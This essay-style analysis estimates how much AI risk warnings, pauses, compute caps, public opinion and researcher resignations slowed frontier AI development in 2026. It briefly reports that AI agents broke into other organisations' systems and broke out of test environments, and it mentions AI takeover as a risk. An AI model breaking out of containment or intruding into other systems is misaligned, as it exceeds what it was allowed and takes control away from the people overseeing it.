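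These forecasters want AI to slow down much more than Anthropic has offered. Lifland favours pausing AI research as soon as possible and then seeking an international agreement. Gould and Bostock argue that Amodei's proposals would not provide the extra "year or two" that he had said would greatly reduce the danger. Small estimates of the delay support both arguments, so someone with a different model should check the results, though this is no reason to reject them.

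### A cap on research computing

A company can partly avoid the effects of a waiting period by working with a slightly older model, but a shortage of chips would be harder to avoid. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes limiting the share of computing power that AI companies may spend on capabilities research. Companies would regularly disclose how they use their chips, and an independent auditor would check the figures.

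In one example, a company starts by spending 64% of its computing power on capabilities research and 19% on serving customers. Smaller shares go to other uses, including 4% for research that does not improve capabilities. Capping capabilities research at 15% of the company's computing power would cut it by more than three quarters. The company could use the freed computing power to serve more customers or do more safety research.

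Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15% cap starting in January 2027 would delay the "intelligence explosion" by a year. That is almost three times the delay to superintelligence that Gould and Bostock expect from a 60-day wait, though the two estimates use different milestones. A cap has a larger effect because it limits experiments every day, including those researchers would otherwise run while a big training run was on hold. Larsen and Dean still think a year would most likely be too short to prevent AI from taking over, and that governments should use it to arrange something more lasting.

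Their estimate is for a proposed cap, and neither of the two companies that paused in 2026 has announced one like it. It also comes from the same group as Lifland's figures, so the doubts about self-improving AI apply here too. Companies might respond to a cap by getting more from each experiment, or by relabelling capabilities research as safety research. An auditor would have to decide which research counts as safety.

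In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, the forecasters elifland and romeo (2026) are unsure whether a cap or a waiting period is better. They would ideally combine the two, because a cap slows research immediately while a waiting period has more of its effect later. They think a cap alone is about as good as a waiting period alone, or slightly better, but would support whichever was much easier to achieve politically.

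Whether safety work slows AI down also depends on where its computing power comes from. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) studies a company that divides its chips between capabilities research, safety research and customers. Giving safety researchers chips that would have served customers doesn't change when AI reaches each level of capability, but giving them chips from capabilities research delays it. In Gan's baseline case, safety research that uses customers' chips cuts the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 51% without any delay. The numbers depend on assumptions that nobody can yet test, but the distinction helps explain the pauses of 2026. If Anthropic uses its spare chips for other capabilities experiments until January, the pretraining delay will slow progress less than if it uses them for customers or safety research.

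### Overhang and lost momentum

Critics of pauses often say that developers will make up the lost time. Unused computing power or ideas can build up during a pause and allow faster progress afterwards. People in the field call this buildup an overhang.

Anthropic could recover part of its six-week delay by training faster afterward. Suppose that its computing power triples every year and that the postponed run would have taken 90 days. Its computing power grows by about 13% during the delay, so the same amount of training would take 79 days on the larger cluster of chips. That would recover 11 of the 42 days. Better methods discovered during the wait could recover some more.

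This problem has influenced the design of waiting periods. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026), a proposal from November, would let a company continue training a model during the wait but use the model only for safety testing. One reason to allow training is that "delaying training results in an algorithmic overhang", a stock of improved methods that the company has not yet used. Another is that developers would have an incentive to submit fewer versions for testing if each test stopped them from training the next.

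An overhang usually shortens a delay but doesn't turn it into a speed-up. In the example, the company would have had the same new chips in January without the pause, and its new model would have been further along. A pause can bring a milestone forward only if it changes something else, such as who is ahead, because a rival that catches up may make everyone race harder.

Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, worries about the leading country's position and writes that halting AI progress and later resuming "in a worse position" seems like a blunder. He is more open to adjusting the speed of development as the risks change. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, is less worried about the race with China. He argues that America's roughly ninefold advantage in computing power for AI matters more than a few months' lead in research, and that a slowdown would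 not remove that advantage as long as China could not get many more chips.

A long pause might also destroy momentum, and the delay could then outlast the pause. AI companies buy chips with money from customers and from investors who expect rapid growth. A company with no new models to sell would probably raise less money and order fewer chips. Its suppliers might then build fewer factories, and some of its researchers would leave. When it resumed training, it might have no stockpile of unused computing power, and it would have to rebuild its teams. Katja Grace's example of human cloning suggests a field can stay stalled for a long time.

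Whether a pause produces more overhang or more lost momentum probably depends on how long it lasts and whether investors expect it to end. Six weeks is too short to change many chip orders or persuade many people to abandon their careers, so a small overhang is more likely than lost momentum. A pause of several years with no clear end could instead cause more lost momentum than overhang, but none of the 2026 halts was nearly long enough to test this.

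Some restrictions outlasted the halts, however. OpenAI resumed its frontier training without internet access, and Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that it also tightened security. These restrictions slow research a little each day, but they do not leave a company with idle chips or a finished plan for a larger model, so it has little to help it catch up later. Any delay they cause is therefore more likely to last.

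## Public wariness and the limits it puts on AI development

Voters and customers can also slow AI development by electing politicians who favor stricter rules, fighting construction near their homes or refusing to use AI products. Most Americans are now wary of AI, but few give catastrophe as their main reason. Their wariness has so far done little harm to the leading companies.

In 2021, 37% of Americans told Pew Research Center that the growing use of AI in daily life made them more concerned than excited. That share was 38% in 2022 and 52% in 2023, and it has barely changed since, according to Pew's *Americans have grown more concerned about AI over time* (2026). In June 2026 it was again 52%, while 9% were more excited than concerned.

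Other pollsters found a dip in the middle of this period. In Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), the share of people who think AI does more harm than good fell from 40% in 2023 to 31% in 2025, then rose to 39% in 2026. Fear of extinction followed a similar path. In April 2023, weeks after the pause letter, YouGov (2023) asked 20,810 American adults how concerned they were that AI would end the human race, and 46% were very or somewhat concerned. That share fell to 43% in November 2023 (YouGov, 2023) and 36% by late 2024 (reported by MarketingProfs), then recovered to 43% in June 2025 (YouGov, 2025) and 45% in spring 2026 (YouGov, 2026).

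YouGov surveys a panel of volunteers, so its figures are more useful for trends than for exact levels. The economist Max Roser compares five surveys that used random samples instead (Roser 2026, *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*). The table adds a sixth, which the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC ran in September (Labow 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*).

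| Pollster, 2026 | Question, in brief | Adults | Warier answer | Keener answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac, March | Will AI do more harm or good in your daily life? | 1,397 | 55% | 34% |
| Gallup, May | Does AI do more harm or good? | 3,270 | 39% | 9% |
| Pew, June | Does growing use of AI make you more concerned or more excited? | 3,488 | 52% | 9% |
| Annenberg, June–July | Will AI's effect on the US be negative or positive? | 1,320 | 42% | 17% |
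| AP-NORC, September | Is AI developing too fast or too slowly? | 2,140 | 64% | 8% |
| Ipsos, October | Is AI bad or good for society? | 2,545 | 17% "extremely bad" | 2% "extremely good" |

The wording clearly matters, since many people choose a middle answer when they can. But the warier answer won every time.

Quinnipiac asked a more alarming question in September 2026: "How concerned are you that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival?" Roser reports that 38% were very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned, a total of 73%. YouGov's figure was 45% six months earlier, but the difference does not show that fear of extinction rose by 28 points. Quinnipiac asked what AI "could potentially" do, while YouGov asked about AI causing the end of the human race, and 18% of YouGov's respondents said they were not sure.

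People can also be very concerned about a disaster they think is unlikely. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) describes a poll of 3,008 registered voters in which 27% said AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues. Politicians have little reason to fear voters who believe AI is likely to cause extinction but vote on other issues.

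Democrats and Republicans may also be drifting apart on AI. Around the start of June, 71% of Democrats and 66% of Republicans thought AI was advancing too quickly, according to YouGov (2026). In AP-NORC's September poll, the figures were 76% and 54%. Some of the change might be due to the different pollsters, but YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) also found a wide gap in September, just after President Trump called fears of AI destroying humanity a hoax. In that poll, 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans called the risks very serious.

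Wariness is weaker in much of the world. Ipsos's 32-country survey, *Global Attitudes on AI 2026*, found people in Asia and Latin America more excited about AI and people in Europe and North America more nervous. In 34 of the 37 countries Gallup surveyed, more adults felt positive than negative about AI (Chalfant, 2026, *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds*). Familiarity does not seem to explain the difference, since people in rich countries with many daily users tended to be more afraid of the future (Gault, 2026, *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway*). If public pressure slows anyone, it will probably slow American companies more than Chinese ones.

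### Did the warnings change people's minds?

The timing of the jump in Pew's surveys suggests the warnings may have contributed to it. Pew ran its 2022 survey in December, about two weeks after ChatGPT came out, and its 2023 survey around the start of August. The pause letter, Geoffrey Hinton's departure from Google and the extinction statement all came between the two. But GPT-4 also came out in that period, and millions of people tried a chatbot for the first time, which could also have contributed to the jump.

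Later polls give less support to the idea that warnings drive opinion. Campaigners became better funded and better organised after 2023, yet Pew's figure stayed flat. Fear of extinction fell by ten points between April 2023 and late 2024, despite the highly publicised dispute over California's SB 1047 during that period. When that fear rose again in early 2025, other worries rose with it. YouGov found that the share of Americans expecting AI to harm society rose from 34% to 47% in six months. A growing negative view of AI in general would explain both increases more easily than a campaign about extinction would.

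Experiments can separate these causes because researchers decide at random who sees a warning. *Existential Risk Narratives About AI Do Not Distract From Its Immediate Harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments with 10,800 participants in total. Some participants read news headlines presenting AI as a catastrophic risk, while others read about its immediate harms or its benefits. The catastrophic headlines made people more concerned about catastrophe and no less concerned about immediate harms, which is evidence against Andrew Ng's complaint that such talk distracts the public. However, participants remained much more worried about immediate harms. Online experiments like these also cannot show whether a headline still affects people when they vote months later.

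*Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment by Heinrich and Witko in which a message about another danger, AI replacing jobs, also increased support for regulation among people who knew more about technology. In the paper's own analysis of a 2023 American survey, people who saw more risk in AI were more likely to support slowing or banning it. This correlation doesn't show that seeing more risk causes that support, because people who already dislike AI companies may both rate the risk higher and favour a ban.

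A longer warning may have a bigger effect than a headline. In March 2026 Nate Soares, who leads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, spoke at Harvard for about 13 minutes. The physicist Greg Kestin then questioned him for 35 minutes, raising counterarguments, and the audience asked questions. Of the roughly 180 people who attended, 89 answered the same anonymous survey before and after. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports that respondents' median estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction or permanently disempower humanity rose from 50% to 70%.

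The median makes the change look larger than it was, because participants chose from seven ranges and the median could only move from the middle of one range to the middle of another. The average rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 89 participants, 29 raised their answer, 6 lowered it, and 54 did not change it.

People new to the subject changed their estimates the most. Among the 15 who had heard only a little about it, nine raised their estimate, none lowered it, and the average rose by 12 points. None of the ten self-described experts raised their estimate, and two lowered it. This suggests that the arguments persuade people mainly when they first hear them, which might help explain why national opinion jumped in 2023 and then stopped changing.

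The Harvard audience was very different from typical voters, though. They had chosen to spend an evening hearing about human extinction, and their median estimate before the talk was ten times the 5% that AI researchers had given to a similar question in 2023. There was also no control group that took both surveys without hearing Soares. Some people may have raised their estimates because he plainly hoped they would. Another 40 people answered only the first survey, and if unpersuaded listeners were more likely to leave or skip the second, the results exaggerate the effect. Kestin and Soares acknowledge the self-selection and the social pressure. They calculate that so many upward shifts would be very unlikely by chance, but the calculation does not establish whether the arguments or the setting caused them.

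A persuasive talk changes national opinion only if many people hear it. If a tenth of American adults heard the case at length and each raised their estimate by 12 points, like the newcomers at Harvard, the national average would rise by only 1.2 points. Headlines reach more people but probably change each person's estimate less.

Warnings about catastrophe therefore probably explain a modest part of Americans' general wariness, perhaps a tenth to a quarter. They probably explain more of the fear of extinction, which fewer people would have picked up from using a chatbot. Both estimates are guesses, and science fiction also explains some of the fear of extinction.

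### The other reasons for worry

Worry about jobs is the strongest rival explanation for public wariness of AI. The share of Americans who expect AI to reduce the number of jobs rose from 56% in April 2025 to 70% in March 2026, according to Quinnipiac University (2026). Gallup put the share at 79% in May. Among adults under 30, the share expecting fewer jobs rose by 13 points in a year, and the share who thought AI did more harm than good rose by 11. Young people who cannot find work can dislike AI without holding any view about superintelligence, and so can workers who fear being replaced. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver, pictured driverless trucks running up and down the motorway all day and night.

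Job fears do not fully explain public wariness of AI. Between August 2024 and June 2025, the share of workers who expected AI to cut jobs in their own industry fell from 48% to 31%, while fear of extinction rose.

Fewer Americans worry about human extinction than about technology's more familiar harms. In a March 2026 YouGov survey about technology in general, 84% were concerned about misinformation, 83% about privacy and 79% about technology's effect on children's development, while only 41% were concerned that a technology would end the human race. On the dangers of AI, YouGov's spring poll found that 63% were very concerned about fake audio and video and 18% about extinction.

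Some public worries are closer to those of risk advocates. In the same spring poll, 57% were very concerned about humans having less oversight of decisions, second only to the share very concerned about fakes. About eight in ten adults told AP-NORC that keeping AI under human control should be a high priority for the government, and roughly as many said the same about protecting workers. But human control can mean stopping a superintelligence from taking over or having a person read a loan application, and people who want the latter may not support a halt in training.

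Public opinion about the pace of AI hardly changed between February and the second half of 2026, even after AI agents had broken into other organisations' systems. In February, 63% of adults said that AI was advancing too quickly, according to Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026). AP-NORC's poll put the figure at 64% after the break-ins, Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic and Dario Amodei's first call for a slowdown. The two pollsters worded the question differently, which could hide a small change but probably not a large one.

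### Opposition to data centres

Public wariness has obstructed AI companies most directly over data centres. In Quinnipiac's March poll, 65% of Americans opposed an AI data centre in their community. Texas Scorecard (2026) reports that 72% cited electricity costs and 64% cited water use. Noise was another main reason, according to The Star's *More than half of US says AI likely to harm them* (2026). Neighbours might make the same complaints about any large factory.

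A Politico poll suggests that support for local data centres depends heavily on electricity bills. At first 37% of respondents supported a new data centre in their area and 28% opposed it, a much more favourable result than Quinnipiac's. Support fell to 23% if the centre would add $5 a month to their bills, and to 12% if it would add $50. RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* reports these figures and adds that more people named higher electricity costs than job losses as their biggest concern.

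Local opponents have stopped or slowed some very large data center projects. Data Center Watch, which tracks such disputes, counted 16 American projects worth $64 billion that opponents blocked ($18 billion) or delayed ($46 billion) between May 2024 and March 2025. It counted another $98 billion worth in the following three months.

These sums overstate the loss to AI. A developer that gives up on one town can often build in another, and a delayed project may have been waiting for a grid connection anyway. Some of the buildings would have served ordinary internet traffic. A project's value also covers many years of construction, so comparing $98 billion with a single year's spending is misleading.

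A generous assumption gives a sense of the possible delay. Suppose that local opposition leaves AI companies with 10% less computing power than they would otherwise have, and that their computing power triples every year. Then:

time behind = 365 × ln(1 ÷ 0.9) ÷ ln(3) ≈ 35 days

The companies would reach each level of computing power about five weeks late. Milestones would be delayed less, partly because companies can prioritize research over customers when chips are scarce.

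Risk advocacy caused very little of this delay. If 5% of the opposition came from fear of catastrophe and would disappear without it, the warnings would account for less than two days. Even 5% may be too high, since moving the computers to the next county wouldn't make a resident who fears extinction any safer. Risk advocates might still give a local campaign money, experts or a grander argument, which could decide a close vote. But a company could satisfy most opponents by paying for its own power plant and using less water, and then train the same model.

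### The 2026 elections

The Star reports that before the November 2026 congressional elections, AI investors, including Marc Andreessen and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, put tens of millions of dollars into electing friendly candidates and lobbying for light regulation. Neither party had much of an advantage on AI. Labow writes that 23% of adults trusted the Democrats more to handle it, 21% the Republicans, and 39% neither.

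Democrats won both houses by wide margins. The law firm WilmerHale (2026) writes in *The 2026 Midterms and AI* that candidates of both parties had campaigned on job losses, electricity bills blamed on data centres, and children's use of chatbots, but it does not list loss of human control. The publication Transformer (2026) judged in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* that AI did not seem to decide votes outside some local races and ballot measures. This fits Jain's finding that few voters rank AI among their main issues.

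The elections may still matter for frontier development. Transformer found that the AI industry's campaign groups had done poorly and those favouring safety had done well, and it thought strong AI legislation had become much more likely. Politicians learn from such contests even when other issues decide them. A senator who believes her colleagues no longer fear industry money may sponsor a bill she would have dropped a year earlier. Groups that want safer AI exist largely because of warnings about catastrophe, so risk advocacy would deserve a larger share of the credit for such a law than for a blocked data centre.

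The new Congress does not sit until January 2027, so the elections had not delayed any model by early December. President Trump can also veto its bills. The voters' reasons for being wary of AI will influence what the laws contain. A rule that makes data centres pay more for electricity, or that keeps companion chatbots away from children, would address complaints that candidates heard from voters, but it would not make a company wait before using a new model in its own research.

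Broader regulation nevertheless has plenty of support. *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI’s Impact* reports on a 2026 survey by the University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center, in which 65% of respondents said the government had done too little to regulate AI. Majorities of Democrats, Republicans and independents agreed.

### People complain about AI and keep using it

Wary customers could slow AI development by leaving companies with less money for chips and staff. So far, Americans have grown more negative about AI while using it more. The share who never used it in everyday life fell from 51% to 38% between April and November 2025, according to NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2026), and the share using it daily rose from 14% to 21%. At work, daily use rose from 15% to 23%. Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* reports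 that 72% of adults have tried at least one major AI tool, up from 50% in November 2024.

Many people who use AI are wary of it. Pew Research Center (2026) found that about a quarter of Americans use chatbots every day, yet more adults expect AI to harm them than to help them. Young adults have turned against AI faster than anyone else in Gallup's surveys, but they continue to adopt it. Katherine Ognyanova, who co-wrote the Rutgers report, says people take up AI because it is "useful, convenient or expected of us".

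Wariness limits what people will let AI do. In a Rutgers survey, fewer than one in ten people would let AI decide on its own who gets a job, a loan, a college place, parole or faster medical treatment. About half would not use it for such decisions at all. Employers, banks and hospitals may therefore automate some work later than they could. But this delays particular uses of AI, and a company can still build a stronger model without selling it for those uses.

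Adoption might have grown faster if people had trusted AI more. In 2025, 51% of Americans who used AI at least weekly expected it to benefit society, about twice the share in the whole population. Distrust may be keeping some people from using AI, but it is equally possible that regular use makes people more positive. Fear of catastrophe is an unlikely reason to avoid a chatbot, because avoiding one does not protect anyone from extinction. Doubts about accuracy are a more likely reason, and 76% of Quinnipiac's respondents said they could trust AI only some of the time or hardly ever.

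Public distrust has not noticeably discouraged investment either. OpenAI's revenue was still growing in mid-2026. On the day Quinnipiac published its March poll, Bloomberg Government's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026) reported that Amazon, Meta, Google and Microsoft planned to spend a combined $650 billion. Nobody has shown that distrust reduced that sum, though a cut of even 1% would have amounted to $6.5 billion.

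## Researchers who decline or leave capabilities work

A researcher who fears AI can turn down a capabilities job, leave one, move to safety work at the same company, or keep a useful result secret. How much each choice delays AI depends on how easily someone else can do the same work.

### Who has refused, left or moved

Some advocates have asked people not to do capabilities work at all. Nate Soares called pushing the frontier "highly anti-social" and asked people to stop. Zvi Mowshowitz warned that people who go into AI to help usually end up working mainly on capabilities. *I Would Have Solved Alignment*, an essay that criticises such appeals, quotes both men. It also describes, without naming them, science students who avoid a doctorate in AI for fear of advancing the field.

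People who never applied for capabilities jobs are almost impossible to identify in the data. A student who reads a warning at 19 and becomes a doctor looks like any other doctor, and may have had several reasons for the choice.

Resignations are easier to see. Stanciuc's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (2026) reports that Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old pretraining researcher, left Anthropic in September 2026 and said he was leaving the industry altogether. He thought the companies' safety work was too weak for the competitive pressure they were under, though he did not call it fake. Huxiu's *为什么顶尖的AI研究员，开始纷纷叛逃自己所在的公司？* (2026) adds that the work at first felt to him much like other mathematical research, but that by the end he feared the models his colleagues would train next.

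Coxon joined OpenAI in 2023 and moved to Anthropic four months before he quit. The move probably didn't slow AI development, because he did capabilities research at both companies.

Many of the best-known researchers to leave AI companies were not working on capabilities. Paul Christiano, who had worked on safety at OpenAI, left in 2021 to found a non-profit for alignment research. Daniel Kokotajlo quit OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign a promise not to criticise it, which Alexander says could have cost him $2 million in shares. He then started the AI Futures Project. *AI safety shake-up* (Barrett, 2026) reports that several researchers responsible for safety at leading AI companies resigned publicly within a week in February 2026. A company that loses such people might even move slightly faster, because fewer staff remain to raise objections.

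People also leave AI companies for reasons other than fear of catastrophe. New York Magazine interviewed eight former employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. According to Huxiu's summary, some feared losing control of AI, while others objected to military work or thought they could study job losses better from outside.

The largest documented shift out of capabilities work came when Anthropic postponed its next pretraining run and moved more than 100 technical employees from pretraining, reinforcement learning and inference (running finished models) to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards. It had already moved dozens of people from the same teams "for the indefinite future", according to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026).

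Other researchers have stayed in their jobs but kept their results private. In 2018 Soares's Machine Intelligence Research Institute decided to keep most new research secret unless it had a specific reason to publish. It worried that its work might help people build more capable AI.

### What researchers tell surveys

AI researchers are divided about whether AI progress should slow down. In 2023 AI Impacts, Katja Grace's research group, surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences. In one question, the group asked what rate of global AI progress over the next five years would make respondents most optimistic about humanity's future. About 35% of those who answered chose a slower rate than the current one, 27% the current rate, and 38% a faster one.

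In the 2024 survey that Alexander cites, 72% of respondents thought AI safety research should be a higher priority, but they may not have wanted less capabilities work.

There is less evidence about what researchers would refuse to do. Baobao Zhang and colleagues surveyed 524 machine learning researchers in 2019 and found that they overwhelmingly opposed researchers working on lethal autonomous weapons, but were much less opposed to work on military logistics. The survey did not measure how many would turn down a well-paid job training frontier models, and respondents could express opposition without giving anything up.

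These surveys also sampled people who had published at AI conferences, so they excluded anyone the warnings had kept out of the field.

### How replaceability works

Suppose that a company's first choice for a job turns it down for fear of catastrophe. The company offers the job to its second choice. If that person accepts and is just as good, the refusal has delayed nothing. If nobody suitable accepts, the company loses the work that its first choice would have done. A simple formula for this loss is:

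lost effort = number who decline × their productivity relative to the replacement × share of posts left unfilled

The result is measured in units of one replacement's work. The formula leaves out what the company loses when it fills a job with someone less productive. That loss matters most for rare talent, so the invented example below includes it.

| | 100 ordinary engineers | One research leader |
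|---|---|---|
| Productivity relative to the replacement | 1.1 | 5 |
| Share of posts left unfilled (for the leader, the chance of it) | 5% | 50% |
| Loss from unfilled posts | 100 × 1.1 × 0.05 = 5.5 | 1 × 5 × 0.5 = 2.5 |
| Loss from weaker replacements | 95 × 0.1 = 9.5 | 0.5 × 4 = 2 |
| Total loss, in replacements' work | 15 | 4.5 |

If a hundred engineers refuse, the company therefore loses the work of only 15. If one research leader refuses and the replacement contributes as much as ten engineers (another invented figure), the company loses the work of 45, three times as much as when the hundred engineers refuse.

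The replacement may also leave a gap elsewhere. If OpenAI fills a post by hiring from Google, Google then has a vacancy of its own. The chain ends when a company leaves a post empty or hires someone from outside frontier AI, such as a physicist or a financial analyst.

To estimate how much lost effort delays milestones, suppose also that the leading companies have 5,000 capabilities staff between them, and that losing 1% of their effort slows progress by 0.5%, because progress also depends on chips. Losing 15 engineers' work would then slow progress by 0.15%, or about half a day per year.

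Even if the warnings had quietly kept 500 such engineers out of the field, the delay would be under three days per year. The delay could be much longer if a few of them would have become research leaders, but nobody knows whether any would have. Arguments about risk have also drawn people into AI, which would offset some of the delay.

Anthropic's transfer could have a larger effect because it moved experienced staff all at once. If the company had 1,000 people in those teams and left the 100 posts empty, its capabilities effort would fall by 10%. On the same assumption about chips, Anthropic would lose about nine days of progress over six months. The loss could be much smaller if Anthropic hires replacements or if the alignment work also makes its models more useful, and larger if the company moved its best people. Risk advocacy probably caused most of any delay, as with the postponed pretraining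 run.

### Pay, chips and AI-written code in 2026

High pay makes refusal less common and less effective. A researcher who quits may lose a fortune, as Coxon probably did, and a company that offers a fortune will have plenty of other applicants. But wealth can make leaving easier. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that Anthropic raised $81 billion when it went public on 19 November. Once employees can sell their shares, some who are worried about the risks may decide they can afford to leave.

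A shortage of chips also reduces the effect of losing an ordinary researcher. If ten people are waiting to run experiments on the same computers and one leaves, the other nine wait less. OpenAI was clearly short of computing power in September, when it stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT plan to preserve capacity for existing ones (Siddiqui, 2026, *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*). Losing someone with a talent for choosing experiments could still hurt a company that can run only a few.

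AI that writes code widens the gap between the engineer and the research leader. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that in August 2026, AI agents at the company worked six hours for every hour employees did. Junior technical jobs made up a smaller share of the company's hiring, and managers increasingly looked for judgement and the ability to work independently. Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, says it hires more very experienced people because the "returns on intuition" have grown (The Decoder, *Anthropic doesn't need junior engineers anymore thanks to AI*).

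A junior programmer who refuses to join Anthropic may therefore be declining a job the company no longer needs to fill. A senior researcher is harder to replace than before, because she can direct many agents at once. Wilmers and colleagues found that human attention had become the bottleneck. Even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents produced. An hour of agent work is not necessarily worth an hour of human work, and the findings come from one company's study of itself. But the research group METR, which had access to Anthropic's internal data and staff, estimated that the company was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR attributed much of the increase to help from AI. The loss of a few dozen ordinary engineers is very small compared with a doubling in speed.

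### When a resignation is also a warning

Coxon's resignation mattered far more as a warning than as lost labour. If he was twice as productive as his likely replacement and there was a 20% chance that Anthropic would leave his post empty, his departure slowed the field by about an hour per year on the assumptions used here. His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026). Senator Bernie Sanders agreed with him and said he would soon introduce a bill to pause AI development.

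Other people had resigned with similar warnings. This time, important employees who were still at Anthropic publicly agreed (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*). That made it harder to dismiss Coxon as a disgruntled former employee.

Within days, Sam Altman told OpenAI's staff that the company might coordinate a slowdown with its rivals, though he admitted that the rivals might refuse. Siddiqui connects Altman's change of tone to the resignations, but also to new disclosures about AI agents breaking out of test environments. OpenAI had already halted some training by then, so Coxon cannot have caused those pauses, but he may have made it easier for Altman to talk openly about slowing down. *Anthropic Researcher's Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes a surge of attention that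 grew when the heads of AI companies called for a slowdown. But Americans' views about the pace of AI hardly changed.

### Does refusal leave the companies less careful?

*I Would Have Solved Alignment* argues that refusing capabilities work changes who builds AI more than whether anyone builds it. If everyone who worries about catastrophe refuses, the people who remain will worry less. Their companies will then hire fewer safety researchers, and safety researchers elsewhere will have worse access to the newest models. Refusal could also weaken the case for regulation, because politicians listen to people who have built leading AI systems. The 2023 extinction statement would have carried less weight without the signatures of such people.

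The objection that refusing capabilities work leaves it to less careful people is strongest for ordinary engineers. If a less worried person can easily take the job, the refusal hardly slows the company and makes it a little less careful. A research leader who refuses causes more delay but also gives up more influence.

Whether to refuse therefore depends on how much influence cautious employees have. One commenter on the essay agreed that these costs were real but wanted people to judge each case separately. He suggested that someone who joins OpenAI to promote safety should keep checking what they are actually working on and whether social pressure has changed their views. Former employees in the New York Magazine interviews said that managers had listened carefully and promised change, then done nothing. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic and chose to stay, wrote that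 the company was trying its best but was "not clearly on track" to solve alignment for superintelligence.

Amodei thinks researchers can influence the industry by choosing between employers. When candidates join Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says other companies almost always become much more interested in the practice once a few candidates have done so. He benefits from this argument, since it encourages people to work for him. Even if he is right, his account is evidence that researchers can make companies more careful, which doesn't necessarily slow them down.

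Events in 2026 gave more support to staying. OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra after its own researchers raised the alarm, and *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) describes elite researchers leading a revolt inside their companies. If every worried researcher had left years earlier, fewer people would have been there to raise the alarm or revolt. But resignations like Coxon's also put pressure on the companies from outside, so staying and leaving can reinforce each other.

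### Keeping results secret

The essay, *I Would Have Solved Alignment, But I Was Worried That Would Advance Timelines*, is even more critical of researchers who withhold safety research. It argues that the resulting delay is minor while the loss to safety is large. Nobody can align a general intelligence without learning something about how to build one, so the most promising safety work will often also help capabilities work. Researchers who avoid such topics may avoid the ones that matter most. If they also keep their findings from each other, they progress more slowly, and the companies that build frontier models cannot use the results.

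The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's secrecy gives this argument some support. Its researchers feared that even discussing their work with other safety researchers would spread a useful way of thinking that would eventually reach OpenAI. The essay quotes an insider who later concluded that "we were overly cautious" and should have shared more.

But the essay never estimates the delay. A rough calculation suggests that it is usually short. If an idea would make AI research 1% faster, and someone else discovers it six months later, keeping it secret delays the field by about two days. If a rival finds it within a month, the delay is about seven hours. Companies also keep their best methods secret for commercial reasons, so risk advocacy explains only part of the secrecy.

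The same commenter made a good case for withholding some results. If an idea is necessary for building human-level AI, someone else will eventually publish it, so a safety researcher can think about it privately until then and discuss it openly afterward. This loses little safety work and may gain some time. The author replied that people would do more good if they stopped worrying about speeding AI up and thought only about reducing the risk. That seems too strong, because extra time can reduce the risk if safety researchers use it well.

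The essay also assumed that people who take the danger very seriously would probably build the first human-level AI "with utmost caution". The commenter doubted this at the time, and the break-ins of 2026 make it harder to believe. If the companies are less careful than the author expected, delay is more valuable, but they also need good safety research more, so their lack of care does not justify keeping all of that research secret.

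### The people who stayed and signed

A company can replace one researcher who refuses, but if most capabilities staff stopped work together, nearly all of their posts would stay empty for months. *Pacing the Frontier*, the statement that AI employees published on 28 July 2026, showed that more than a thousand of them could agree on something, though they did not threaten to stop work.

*Pacing the Frontier* warns that AI companies may be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities could then grow faster than people can understand or control. It says no company or country wants to slow down alone, and that the tools for slowing everyone together do not exist. It therefore asks the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools.

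*1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026) reports 1,134 signatories at the launch, and more people signed later. They included many of the most senior people in the field, such as Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao and Google DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg. Anthropic and OpenAI officially endorsed the statement. Staff who signed were therefore hardly defying their managers, and the companies gave up nothing by supporting it.

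The signatories disagreed about how urgently to act. Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers are asking for Washington's help* that Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had spoken to many of them, said "they don't want a pause". They wanted the option of slowing down later. But Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote in a personal comment that "we must coordinate to slow down the race". John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wanted companies to start designing ways to coordinate before the government got involved. Zhao warned that a badly designed system could make things worse.

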